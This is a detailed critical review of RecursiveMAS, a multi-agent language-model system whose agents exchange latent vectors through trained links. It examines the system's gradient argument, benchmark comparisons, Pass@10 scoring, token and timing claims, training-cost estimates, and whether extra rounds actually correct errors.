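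Even a lower bound that held for every link wouldn't guarantee one for several links in a row. For example, if one matrix keeps the first of two numbers and erases the second, and another does the reverse, each has a norm of 1, but together they erase everything. Lower bounds on norms therefore can't be multiplied across handovers the way upper bounds like the one for text can. The argument with a fixed v is more useful here because it shows that a direction chosen in advance survives an untrained link. But the loop uses the same links in every round, so by the second round the gradient already depends on their weights and the argument no longer applies.

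The theorem's largest omission is the language models. The gradient has to cross a whole frozen model between one outer link and the next, and the theorem does not cover that step. The appendix of *Learning to Communicate* analyzes a general chain in which each agent's state replaces the previous one. If every stage shrinks small changes to at most a fraction ρ of their size, K stages shrink the gradient to at most ρ^K of its original size. With ρ = 0.5 and eight stages, at most 0.4% would remain. This result is conditional, and the paper does not claim that real systems shrink changes this way. But RecursiveMAS does have this chain structure, because each agent's slot holds only the previous agent's vectors. DiffMAS instead adds every agent's states to a growing record that the last agent can read directly, so a correction can reach the first agent without crossing all the others.

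The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) instead attributes the stable training to Zou and colleagues' decision to freeze the models and train only the links. Freezing stops the models from changing while the links adapt to them, though it doesn't shorten the gradient's path. The RecursiveMAS paper has no measurements of gradient size that could distinguish this explanation from the theorem's. The links did learn, so some usable signal must have reached them.

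The strength of that signal also depends on the solver. The loss on the final answer is also computed from a softmax, and its gradient with respect to each token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. If the solver already gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the gradient starts at a size of about 0.01, and even links that preserve it perfectly deliver only 0.01 to the planner. The gradient starts at 0.99 if the solver is just as confident in a wrong token. This math underlies Seddik and Fard's objection that the links learn little from questions the solver can answer alone.

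## Benchmark experiments on accuracy

Zou and colleagues compared the accuracy of RecursiveMAS and six other methods on the same questions. RecursiveMAS scored highest on all six benchmarks in their main comparison. It led by 10 and 13.4 percentage points on two small mathematics contests and by 2.1 to 3.4 points on the other four.

### The questions and the competitors

The experiments as a whole used nine benchmarks:

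| Benchmark | Content | An answer is correct if |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and similar fields | the number matches |
| AIME 2025 and AIME 2026 | 30 problems each from a hard US mathematics contest | at least one of ten attempts gives the right number |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | the letter matches |
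| MedQA | multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams | the letter matches |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | recent programming problems | the program passes hidden tests |
| MBPP Plus | short Python functions | the program passes the tests |
| HotpotQA | questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles | a large Qwen model accepts it |
| Bamboogle | questions that take several searches to answer | a large Qwen model accepts it |

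The main comparison includes only the first six of these benchmarks, counting the two AIME contests separately and leaving out MBPP Plus. Zou and colleagues used MBPP Plus for the Light system and the distillation arrangement, and the two search benchmarks only for the deliberation arrangement.

The main comparison uses the Scaled system with three rounds. Its three agents are small by the standards of late 2026. The largest open models in the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, have 2.8 trillion and 2.4 trillion parameters, several hundred times as many as any of the agents.

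Two of the competing methods use the solver alone, trained further on the same data as RecursiveMAS. One solver was fully fine-tuned, which adjusts all of the model's parameters. The other was trained with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices. These matrices have about as many parameters as the RecursiveLinks.

Three other methods involve several agents that communicate in text. In Mixture-of-Agents, a layer of agents answers the question, and the agents in the next layer read all those answers before writing their own. TextGrad has a language model criticize a system's output, then uses the criticism to revise the system's instructions. Recursive-TextMAS is the text version of RecursiveMAS. The sixth baseline is LoopLM, the looped single model.

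Zou and colleagues write that all methods use identical underlying models and comparable training budgets, which they define by the number of trained parameters, the rounds and the training set. That can't be quite right for LoopLM, since they ran it as Ouro-2.6B, a different model with its own training. They also don't explain what, if anything, they trained in the text system. If they didn't train its agents, the gap between it and RecursiveMAS would reflect the effects of both the vectors and the training.

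### The main comparison

The last two rows of this table compare RecursiveMAS with the best competitor on each benchmark. All other figures are the percentages that Zou and colleagues report.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | MedQA | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver with LoRA | 83.1 | 62.0 | 76.1 | 37.4 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Solver with full fine-tuning | 83.2 | 62.8 | 77.0 | 38.6 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
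| Mixture-of-Agents | 79.8 | 47.6 | 57.5 | 27.0 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| TextGrad | 84.9 | 62.5 | 77.2 | 39.8 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| LoopLM | 84.6 | 48.1 | 56.4 | 24.9 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| Recursive-TextMAS | 85.8 | 61.6 | 77.0 | 38.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| RecursiveMAS | 88.0 | 66.2 | 79.3 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Lead in percentage points | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 10.0 |
| Relative gain | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.7% | 7.8% | 18.3% | 13.0% |

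The paper's headline figure of 8.3% is the average of the six relative gains in the last row. The average lead is 5.7 percentage points. The two AIME contests have only 60 problems in total, but they account for almost two thirds of the headline figure. Without them, the average lead is 2.7 points and the average relative gain is 4.6%.

No single competitor was best on every benchmark. TextGrad led or tied for the lead among the competitors on four, full fine-tuning on three and the text system on two. Comparing RecursiveMAS with the best competitor on each benchmark is therefore a demanding standard, and RecursiveMAS beat each individual competitor by more than 8.3% on average.

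On their project page, Zou and colleagues describe the 8.3% as an average across all benchmarks and list the 13.0% gain under code generation, but the table gives 13.0% for AIME 2026 and 7.8% for LiveCodeBench.

The text system's scores here also differ from those in the paper's results for each number of rounds. With three rounds, it scored 58.6% on GPQA-Diamond and 36.5% on LiveCodeBench there, and 61.6% and 38.7% here. Zou and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it doesn't affect the 8.3%, since the text system wasn't the best competitor on either benchmark.

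### Ten attempts at thirty problems

For the AIME contests, the researchers used a measure called Pass@10. The system attempts each problem ten times, and the problem counts as solved if any of the attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

1 − (1 − p)^10

A problem that the system gets right one time in ten therefore has a 65% chance of counting as solved, and one that it gets right three times in ten has a 97% chance.

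Zou and colleagues say they chose Pass@10 to test robustness, but it measures whether a system finds the answer at least once in ten attempts and barely reflects how consistently it does so. RecursiveMAS may have gone from almost never solving a few problems to solving them occasionally, without becoming much more reliable on the rest. It may also have become more reliable on problems that every method solves within ten attempts, which Pass@10 wouldn't show. The average score for a single attempt would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give it.

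The measure also makes the AIME scores look high compared with most published ones. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced LoopLM, reports that Ouro-2.6B solved 50.3% of the AIME 2025 problems with one attempt and 76.7% with ten. A reader who compared RecursiveMAS's 86.7% with another model's single-attempt score could overestimate RecursiveMAS by as much as that 26.4-point difference.

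The developers' results in the same paper suggest that LoopLM underperformed in Zou and colleagues' tests. Zou and colleagues recorded 66.7% on AIME 2025, three problems fewer than the developers did with the same measure, and 48.1% on GPQA, where the developers reported 52.7%. If the developers' AIME score replaced the one in the table, LoopLM would become the best competitor on that contest, and the headline figure would fall from 8.3% to 7.4%.

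Each contest has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. On AIME 2025, RecursiveMAS solved 26 problems and its best competitors solved 22. This result favours RecursiveMAS most if it solved every problem that a competitor solved, plus four more. Even then, if two equally good methods differed on four problems, there would be a one in eight chance that either method got all four right. The two contests together are more convincing. RecursiveMAS solved 52 of the 60 problems and the fully fine-tuned solver solved 45. If two equally good methods differed on seven problems, the chance that either method got all seven right would be only one in 64. The evidence is weaker if RecursiveMAS also missed some problems that the fine-tuned solver got right.

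The AIME scores in the main comparison look like single measurements, although Zou and colleagues state that their results are averages over five runs, which should reduce the noise. All fourteen scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30. Averages over five runs usually fall between whole numbers, as more than half of the AIME scores do in the paper's results for each number of rounds.

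The results by number of rounds are better evidence that the AIME lead is real. RecursiveMAS leads the text system in both years at one, two and three rounds, by 6.0 to 15.3 points. Random variation in the sampled answers is unlikely to produce a lead in all six comparisons. However, the comparisons draw on the same 60 problems, and a different set could give a larger or smaller lead.

### How much scores vary between runs

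The leads on the other four benchmarks are small enough for ordinary variation between runs to matter. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model gets different scores on the same test. In 26 of the GPQA-Diamond runs reported in *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), one model's scores ranged from 62.1% to 75.8%, with all but two between 64.7% and 69.7%. The same model scored between 43.3% and 70.0% on AIME 2025.

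RecursiveMAS leads by 3.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, averaged over five runs of each method. A gap that size between single runs would mean little, but five-run averages vary less than half as much, so the lead is probably more than noise, though its exact size is uncertain.

Zou and colleagues report much less variation, with an average standard deviation of 0.4 points across the five runs. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so this is less than one question. Such a small variation is hard to reconcile with the other study, or with the single-run scores in the group's RecursiveMAS repository. Most of those scores are close to the paper's: 88.5% on MATH500, 65.7% on GPQA-Diamond, 42.1% on LiveCodeBench and the same 86.7% on AIME 2025. On AIME 2026 the system solved one more problem than in the paper. But on MedQA it scored 82.7%, compared with 79.3% in the paper.

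That difference of 3.4 points is larger than the system's lead on MedQA. If the standard deviation is near 0.4, chance can't explain the difference, so the group probably changed something in the set-up. The difference favours the system, but the repository has no new scores for the competitors, which might also have improved.

### The solver without any help

The main comparison has no row for the solver, Qwen3.5-4B, as Alibaba released it. Zou and colleagues report the released model's scores on four of the six benchmarks in their results for the distillation arrangement, where the same model is the learner.

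| System | AIME 2026 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver as released | 76.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 77.9 |
| Solver with LoRA | 73.3 | 62.0 | 37.4 | 76.1 |
| Solver with full fine-tuning | 76.7 | 62.8 | 38.6 | 77.0 |
| Recursive-TextMAS | 73.3 | 61.6 | 38.7 | 77.0 |
| RecursiveMAS | 86.7 | 66.2 | 42.9 | 79.3 |

On MedQA, the solver as released beat every competitor in the main comparison, including both fine-tuned versions of itself. Including it as a competitor would cut RecursiveMAS's lead on MedQA from 2.1 points to 1.4. The headline figure would fall only slightly, to about 8.1%.

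LoRA made the solver worse on three of the four benchmarks, and full fine-tuning raised its average by only 0.2 points. These results offer little support for Zou and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning strengthened individual agents relative to their original versions. Alibaba had already trained this model extensively to solve problems, and the example solutions in a small data set may have been no better than its own. Equal training budgets are therefore a less demanding test than they sound, because the competitors gained almost nothing from their training.

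In the text system, three agents exchanged text over three rounds and scored about a point lower, on average, than the solver did alone. Mixture-of-Agents did much worse, scoring 47.6% on GPQA-Diamond compared with the solver's 61.4%. The other two models, Gemma3-4B and Llama3.2-3B, are weaker, and their mistakes probably misled the agents that read them.

With the same two weaker partners, RecursiveMAS scored on average 5.2 points higher than the solver alone, or 3.6 points higher excluding AIME. Something about the trained links made the partners useful, or at least kept them from lowering accuracy.

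The accuracy gain could also have had little to do with the solver's partners. The links put trained vectors into the solver's prompt, and well-chosen vectors can improve a model's answers even if they contain no information about the particular question, much as a good general instruction can. Testing a solver that received trained vectors without a planner or critic would separate the two explanations, but Zou and colleagues didn't include one in their comparisons.

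### The solver with more room to write

Qwen3.5-4B normally runs in thinking mode, writing a long chain of thought before its answer. Zou and colleagues instead ran all Qwen models in Instruct mode, in which the model starts its answer directly but can still reason step by step within it.

The researchers also capped answers at 2,000 tokens for MATH500, 4,000 for science, medicine and programming, and 16,000 for AIME. If an answer reached the limit without a result, they added "Final Answer:" to make the model give one.

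These limits are far below those recommended by Qwen, the Alibaba team that developed the model. In the model's documentation, the team advises allowing 32,768 tokens for most questions and 81,920 for mathematics and programming contests. So the solver had an eighth of the recommended length on GPQA-Diamond, a fifth on AIME and a twentieth on LiveCodeBench.

Qwen reports that Qwen3.5-4B scores 76.2% on GPQA-Diamond and 55.8% on LiveCodeBench v6 with thinking mode on. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a different model and uses Qwen3.5-4B for comparison, gives scores with thinking on and off. *Qwen3.5 4B (Non-reasoning)*, a web page of results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives another GPQA score with thinking off.

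| System and source of the score | Thinking mode | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone, Zou and colleagues | off | 61.4 | 38.4 |
| RecursiveMAS, Zou and colleagues | off | 66.2 | 42.9 |
| Solver alone, *Qwen3.5 4B (Non-reasoning)* | off | 71.2 | not given |
| Solver alone, *Mellum2 Technical Report* | off | 76.8 | 51.0 |
| Solver alone, *Mellum2 Technical Report* | on | 76.8 | 59.4 |
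| Solver alone, Qwen | on | 76.2 | 55.8 |

With its normal settings, the solver alone scores about 10 points higher on GPQA-Diamond and 13 points higher on LiveCodeBench than the full three-agent system did in Zou and colleagues' tests. The prompts and the selection of programming problems may have differed somewhat between the tests, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

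Switching off thinking mode doesn't explain most of the gap, since other testers got at least 71% on GPQA-Diamond with thinking mode off. The 4,000-token limit is the more likely cause. RecursiveMAS's answers on GPQA-Diamond averaged about 2,500 tokens, so a fair number of them probably reached the limit. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, may also have contributed. Zou and colleagues set it to 0.6 for most tasks and 0.2 for programming, while Qwen recommends 1.0 for reasoning in Instruct mode.

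None of this makes the main comparison unfair, provided that all the methods had the same limits, but it means the comparison measures how well each method does when the final agent has little room to write. The planner's and critic's latent steps don't count towards the limit, so they give the system extra computation when the solver is short of it. With 32,768 tokens, the solver could do much of that planning in its own answer, and the advantage of the loop might shrink or disappear. Zou and colleagues didn't test this.

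Letting Qwen3.5-4B write at greater length would probably improve its answers to science questions more than adding two other models and training links between them. But writing more takes more time and computing, and avoiding that is one of the main arguments for RecursiveMAS.

AIME shows the effect of thinking mode more clearly. On the 2025 and 2026 contests together, *Mellum2 Technical Report* lists the model's accuracy as 38.3% without thinking and 68.3% with it, equivalent to 23 and 41 of the 60 problems. Zou and colleagues report 76.7% for the solver on AIME 2026, also without thinking, so the ten attempts probably explain much of that score.

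### The smaller planner-critic-solver system

Zou and colleagues compared the Light system only with its own text version. With three rounds, the scores were:

| System | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | GPQA-Diamond | MedQA | MBPP Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light in text | 69.1 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 28.7 | 28.5 | 29.3 |
| Light with vectors | 77.8 | 34.0 | 20.0 | 32.6 | 31.7 | 37.4 |

On MATH500, the version that exchanges vectors beat the text version by 8.7 points, compared with a 2.4-point lead for the Scaled system in the same set of results. GPQA-Diamond and MedQA offer four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%, which makes the scores on them less impressive than they look. The solver is a specialised mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, and neither version of the system has much medical knowledge. Exchanging vectors didn't supply that knowledge, as the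 31.7% score on MedQA shows.

Across both sizes, Zou and colleagues report an average relative gain of 20.2% over the text version at three rounds. The average gain in percentage points is 7.2. One result raises the relative average considerably. On AIME 2025, the Light system went from 18.0% to 34.0%, which is about five more problems out of 30 but a relative gain of 89%. The other eleven results average a relative gain of 14%.

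### Specialists, tools and a larger partner

Zou and colleagues compare the mixture, deliberation and distillation arrangements with single agents, and don't test the same agents exchanging text. These results therefore show whether a group that shares vectors beats one of its members, but not whether sharing vectors is the reason.

| Arrangement and system | AIME 2026 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MedQA | MBPP Plus | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
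|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture: best specialist | 43.3 | 37.4 | 21.5 | 48.1 | – | – | – |
| Mixture: RecursiveMAS | 46.7 | 43.0 | 23.8 | 61.7 | – | – | – |
| Deliberation: tool-caller alone | 86.7 | 63.1 | – | – | – | 39.6 | 49.8 |
| Deliberation: RecursiveMAS | 90.0 | 65.0 | – | – | – | 41.4 | 53.7 |
| Distillation: learner alone | 76.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 77.9 | 67.5 | – | – |
| Distillation: RecursiveMAS | 83.3 | 70.0 | 40.1 | 83.0 | 71.9 | – | – |
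| Distillation: expert alone | 90.0 | 72.7 | 46.2 | 86.0 | 73.4 | – | – |

The paper reports improvements of 6.2% for the mixture, 4.8% for deliberation and 8.0% for distillation, but the first figure is an average difference in percentage points and the other two are relative gains. The mixture's relative gain is about 15%, and the gains for deliberation and distillation are 2.7 and 5.3 percentage points.

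The mixture's best result is on MedQA, where it beat the science specialist by 13.6 points. The specialists are weak baselines, though. The science model scored 27.0% on GPQA-Diamond, barely better than guessing, and the mathematics model was the best of the three on those science questions. The results table also has no score for the summarizer alone, which writes the final answer and is a newer-generation model than the specialists. If the summarizer could get around 60% on MedQA by itself, the specialists would have contributed almost nothing.

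In the deliberation arrangement, most of the improvement on AIME 2026 comes from the tools. Qwen3.5-4B solved 76.7% of the problems without tools and 86.7% with Python and web search, which equals the score of the whole Scaled system. Adding a reflector that communicates in vectors raised the score to 90.0%, a gain of one problem. Of the four benchmarks, Bamboogle showed the largest gain, at 3.9 points, but this is only about five of its 125 questions.

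Distillation raised the learner's score on all five benchmarks, but the learner still scored below the expert on each. It closed about three quarters of the gap between them on GPQA-Diamond and MBPP Plus, half on AIME 2026 and less than a quarter on LiveCodeBench. Anyone who has room for both models could get better answers by using the expert alone, so using them together makes sense only if it saves enough time.

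The learner in the distillation arrangement is the same model as the solver in the Scaled system, so comparing the two gives a rough test of whether a better partner sends more useful vectors. The expert, with 9 billion parameters, is much stronger than the Gemma and Llama models in the Scaled system. In the paper, the learner with the expert's help scored almost 4 points higher than the Scaled system on GPQA-Diamond and MedQA, but about 3 points lower on AIME 2026 and LiveCodeBench. The single runs in the repository only partly match these results. The distillation arrangement led by 3.0 points on GPQA-Diamond and by 0.9 on LiveCodeBench, tied on MedQA and solved one problem fewer on AIME 2026. If the vectors mainly conveyed what the partner had worked out, the expert should have helped more on all four benchmarks, but it clearly did so in both sets of results only on GPQA-Diamond.

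## Measurements of time, tokens and training cost

With one round, RecursiveMAS was 1.2 times as fast as its own text version. With two rounds it was 1.9 times as fast, and with three rounds 2.4 times. It used 34.6%, 65.5% and 75.6% fewer tokens. Zou and colleagues base these figures on twelve results, from the Light and Scaled systems on six benchmarks each. For the Scaled system on two of those benchmarks, they report:

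| Messages | Rounds | MATH500, seconds | MATH500, tokens | AIME 2025, seconds | AIME 2025, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 | 2,401 | 1,471 | 8,462 | 9,397 |
| Text | 2 | 3,958 | 2,794 | 14,380 | 16,372 |
| Text | 3 | 6,010 | 4,100 | 19,304 | 23,651 |
| Vectors | 1 | 1,701 | 816 | 7,784 | 6,338 |
| Vectors | 2 | 1,974 | 953 | 8,178 | 5,314 |
| Vectors | 3 | 2,320 | 893 | 8,981 | 5,342 |

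The token counts are averages per problem, but the times must be totals for a whole benchmark, since a system of this size wouldn't need 40 minutes to write 893 tokens. For the 500 problems of MATH500, 2,320 seconds is about 4.6 seconds per problem. The group's code processes questions in batches, often of 16 or 32, so running one question at a time would give different times and perhaps a different speedup.

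The published token savings match those calculated from the totals across all twelve results, which at three rounds are 25,323 tokens for RecursiveMAS and 103,886 for the baseline. Speedups calculated from total seconds are 1.2, 1.8 and 2.3, while averaging the twelve separate speedups gives 1.4, 2.0 and 2.5, so the choice of method matters little. Comparisons with other latent systems are harder. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) lists reductions in waiting time of 2 to 24 times, but warns that the studies used different hardware and timed different parts of the process.

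### Compared with one round of text

All of these figures compare equal numbers of rounds, but extra rounds don't make the text system more accurate, so its users would have no reason to run more than one. The text system's average accuracy over the twelve results was 50.7% with one round, 49.9% with two and 49.7% with three. *From Recursion to Convolution* reports the same pattern on MATH500, where the text system's accuracy fell from 71.4% with one round to 69.6% with three.

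Over all twelve results, three rounds of RecursiveMAS took 8% longer than that single round of text, but used 38% fewer tokens and scored 6.2 percentage points higher. They were slightly faster than the text round on MATH500 (2,320 seconds against 2,401) and slower on AIME 2025 (8,981 against 8,462). Two rounds of RecursiveMAS took 6% less time than the text round and scored 5.1 points higher.

RecursiveMAS mostly offers better accuracy in about the same time. The 2.4-fold speedup applies only when the alternative is running three rounds in text. The accuracy advantage may also depend on the set-up, because in *From Recursion to Convolution* three rounds with vectors scored 71.4% on MATH500, the same as the text system scored with one round.

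### Compared with a single model

The solver alone is a harder competitor than the text system, since it is about as accurate and doesn't have to wait for anyone. Zou and colleagues give its running time in their results for the distillation arrangement, along with that of Qwen3.5-9B, the larger model that serves as the expert there. Four benchmarks overlap with the Scaled system's:

| System | AIME 2026, seconds | GPQA-Diamond, seconds | LiveCodeBench, seconds | MedQA, seconds | Average accuracy |
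|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 4,495 | 1,289 | 5,396 | 1,183 | 63.6% |
| Scaled in text, one round | 9,376 | 2,190 | 8,867 | 1,522 | 63.2% |
| Scaled with vectors, three rounds | 9,623 | 2,638 | 10,186 | 1,912 | 68.6% |
| Distillation arrangement | 5,967 | 1,671 | 6,863 | 1,436 | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 9,473 | 2,558 | 9,352 | 2,124 | 73.7% |

The Scaled system with three rounds took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as the solver alone and scored 5 points higher. The text system with a single round took 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as the solver and scored no higher. *Agent Primitives* (2026), which tested other systems of this kind, similarly found that agents exchanging text often took four to six times as long as a single agent, while agents sharing internal states took only moderately longer.

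Qwen3.5-9B alone looks like a better choice than the Scaled system. It took slightly less time in total and was more accurate on all four benchmarks, by about 5 points on average. It also has fewer parameters, at 9 billion compared with about 11 billion for the system's three agents combined. Someone with enough memory for those agents could run Qwen3.5-9B instead, without having to train any links.

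The distillation arrangement took about a third less time than the Scaled system and was slightly more accurate on average. The expert alone took about 1.5 times as long as the distillation arrangement, which is the speed advantage Zou and colleagues report. The arrangement gives a middle option to users who can't wait for the larger model's full answer but can wait 20% to 30% longer than the small model takes.

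The rows for the Scaled system come from a different table than the other three, so comparisons between them are less reliable. Zou and colleagues used two kinds of chip, the H100 and the older A100, and two software packages for running models. They don't say which combination produced each timing. If the single models ran on the faster chips, the hardware accounts for part of the gap. The comparison of the distillation arrangement with its own two models is more reliable because those times are reported together.

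### Whether latent steps count as tokens

The token counts for RecursiveMAS almost certainly include only text, because they hardly change with the number of rounds. Going from one round to three adds 192 latent steps at the released default of m = 32. If these steps counted as tokens, the totals should have risen by about that much, but seven of the twelve fell and the largest rise was 92.

Token counts miss most of the running time that an extra round adds. In the rerun in *From Recursion to Convolution*, RecursiveMAS generated 558 tokens per problem on MATH500 with one round and 556 with three, while the running time rose from 1,409 to 2,658 seconds. The RecursiveMAS paper itself reports 75.6% fewer tokens but a speedup of only 2.4 times. If time depended only on tokens, the system would be about four times as fast.

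This omission matters more when the text is short. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a group of four agents, all running Qwen3.5-4B. On one benchmark, the model alone wrote 393 tokens per problem, while the group wrote 898 when its agents exchanged text and 286 when they shared internal states. When they shared internal states, the first three agents also took 40 latent steps each, which brings the total to 406, slightly more than for the model alone.

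Latent steps also take time because they must run one after another. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Blocks*, trained a small network to produce an agent's whole message at once, with the result of a sequence of latent steps as the training target. Their system ran 2.5 times as fast as one that took the steps, but was 0.72 points less accurate. They count text tokens and sequential steps separately, which is a clearer way to report computation than a single token figure.

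Other studies also show that counts of calls and tokens can leave out computation. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) describes a log that recorded no extra generation calls and a message size of zero for LatentMAS, although each message took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds on average to construct. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) reports that a looped model wrote about 35% fewer tokens with four loops than with one, but cautions that each token takes more computation when the model loops more.

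If a provider bills per token, the saving depends on whether it also charges for latent steps. A latent step takes roughly nine tenths of the computation of a token, so a provider that didn't charge for latent steps would have to recover the cost elsewhere, probably through a higher price per token. If it charged the same for both, a three-round RecursiveMAS answer on MATH500 at m = 80 would be billed as 1,533 tokens. That is 63% less than the 4,100 tokens of three text rounds, but slightly more than the 1,471 tokens of one. On AIME 2025, where answers are longer, RecursiveMAS would cost 36% less than one text round.

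### The cost of training

Zou and colleagues also compare the cost of training the links with the cost of fine-tuning the solver:

| Method | Trained parameters | Peak memory | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4.21 billion | 41.40 GB | $9.67 |
| LoRA | 15.92 million | 21.67 GB | $6.64 |
| RecursiveMAS | 13.12 million | 15.29 GB | $4.27 |

VentureBeat reported these results to business readers and described RecursiveMAS as remarkably cheap to train, but the figures probably cover only part of the system.

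The paper's parameter count matches that of a single inner link in Zou and colleagues' released code, including normalisation and other small terms. The Scaled system has three inner links with about 45 million parameters in total, and three outer links with about 112 million. If the links in the paper were the same size as those in the code, the whole system trains about 157 million parameters. This is less than 2% of the parameters in the three models but ten times as many as LoRA trained, so the two methods were not matched on trainable parameters.

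The memory figure of 15.29 GB is per agent, which is given in the paper's text but not in the table. The three models have about 11 billion parameters, which take up 22 GB at the usual two bytes each, even before training. If every agent needs 15.29 GB, the system needs about 46 GB, which is more than full fine-tuning of the solver needs.

The dollar figure is harder to check, but it looks too low for the whole procedure. Training a model involves three steps that take roughly equal amounts of computation: running the model, sending the gradient back through it, and calculating a change to each parameter. LoRA skips most of the third step, which fits with its cost, about two thirds that of full fine-tuning. Training an inner link requires only the first step, because the loss compares the link's output directly with the target embeddings. Training the outer links requires the first two, and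 with three rounds each example passes through as many as nine agent turns. That should cost more than LoRA on a single solver, unless Zou and colleagues used far fewer examples or much shorter texts. The $4.27 figure would be more plausible for one agent's inner link.

The estimate also seems to leave out data preparation. Zou and colleagues write that they measured cost by GPU usage, and they mention only training. Before that, the 397-billion-parameter model had to write two plans for every training example. Fine-tuning the solver requires just the original answers, so only RecursiveMAS has this expense. It was probably small, since the mathematics and medical collections have about a thousand questions each, but RecursiveMAS is only $2.37 cheaper than LoRA.

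None of these corrections would make training expensive. Even at ten times the published figure, it would be a one-time cost of about $43. For heavy users, running time matters more, because each answer takes roughly twice as long as it would with the solver alone.

### What running the system requires

The links need access to the models' internals, which closed commercial interfaces don't provide, so a user has to run open models on owned or rented hardware. The user then pays for time and memory, so using fewer tokens lowers the bill only as far as it shortens the running time. The Scaled system needs enough memory for three models at once. VentureBeat points out that agents running on the same model can share one copy of it and differ only in their links. This would reduce the memory needed for the deliberation arrangement but not for the Scaled system.

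The links also tie the system to particular models. A text system can switch to a better solver, open or closed, the day it comes out. In RecursiveMAS, the new model would need its own inner link and new outer links to and from its neighbours, and the training would have to run again.

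## Whether further rounds re-examine the reasoning

Zou and colleagues show that RecursiveMAS systems with more rounds got more answers right in their tests, but they don't show an agent finding an error and fixing it. One of two outside groups that ran the system found no gain from extra rounds. Reports on RecursiveMAS described agents that go back over their reasoning and correct it, and the project page makes a similar claim under the heading "Recursion Self-Corrects across Rounds".

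### What an extra round could be doing

An extra round could help simply by adding computation. The problem passes through all three models again, and a model may benefit from this even if the vectors it receives contain nothing useful. Hao and colleagues' filler tokens did almost as well as real latent thoughts on the network puzzles, so the content of the extra positions doesn't always matter.

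A second possibility is refinement, in which each round improves the previous round's estimate. For example, one method for finding the square root of 2 repeatedly replaces a guess x with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.4142. The guesses get better, but no step checks for mistakes, and the method applies the same calculation to good and bad guesses. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) proposes that looped models reason in roughly this way, by learning to move their vectors towards a stable point that corresponds to a valid solution.

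The claim that the system repairs its reasoning is stronger, because it requires the system to change wrong steps and leave right ones alone. This is what people usually mean when they say that someone corrected their own reasoning.

To test whether further rounds refine the reasoning or only add computation, researchers could keep the number of passes the same and replace each message with noise or with a message from another question. If accuracy held up, the content of the messages wouldn't matter. The RecursiveMAS paper does not include this test. Another control would give a one-round system the same number of latent steps as a three-round one. At m = 80, a three-round answer uses 640 latent steps, so the planner and the critic would need 320 each in the one-round system.

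Showing that later rounds repair mistakes would take a different test, such as planting a known error in the planner's message and checking whether those rounds change that step in particular. Even a count of how many answers the extra rounds fixed and how many they spoiled would help, but Zou and colleagues don't report one. On MATH500, the Scaled system's accuracy rose from 86.3% with one round to 88.2% with three, a net gain of about ten problems. The extra rounds might have fixed ten answers and spoiled none, or fixed 60 and spoiled 50. The second result would look more like answering the questions again from scratch than like correcting mistakes.

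When agents exchange text, researchers can trace individual errors and find patterns that an average score for each round would hide. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts where errors arise as these agents deliberate. Errors peaked in the second round, after the agents had seen each other's first answers. Later rounds had fewer new errors, but a larger share of their failures came from not recovering from earlier errors.

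RecursiveMAS also seems to get little training in correcting mistakes. Even a one-round system has a critic to check the planner's work. In a second round, the planner also receives the solver's vectors, but it is prompted only to use them to write a plan. If Seddik and Fard are right about how training works, the links were trained mostly on plans that a larger model wrote with access to the correct answer, and rarely on wrong plans.

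### Accuracy from one round to three

The table gives each system's average accuracy, in percent, over the six benchmarks. The last two rows come from Seddik and Fard, who retrained the links with the original loss.

| System | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled with vectors | 71.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| Scaled in text | 68.1 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| Light with vectors | 36.6 | 38.2 | 38.9 |
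| Light in text | 33.4 | 32.1 | 31.7 |
| Scaled with vectors, retrained | 72.2 | – | 66.5 |
| Light with vectors, retrained | 32.9 | – | 32.5 |

In Zou and colleagues' tests, going from one round to three raised accuracy by 3.1 points for the Scaled system and 2.3 for Light. The gains were small, but accuracy rose with each added round on all six benchmarks for both systems, which would be unlikely if the extra rounds did nothing. Longer answers can't explain the gains, since the solver wrote about as much after three rounds as after one.

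The paper emphasises a different number, RecursiveMAS's lead over the text system, which grows from 3.4 points with one round to 7.2 with three. Almost half of the final lead existed after one round, before any agent could revisit anything. RecursiveMAS's improvement accounts for 2.7 points of the rest, and the text system's decline for 1.0.

Even the 2.7 points may not come entirely from the extra rounds during answering. Zou and colleagues write that a system answers with the same number of rounds it had in training. The three columns therefore probably compare systems with different links, each trained for a different number of rounds, and training through three rounds may produce better links.

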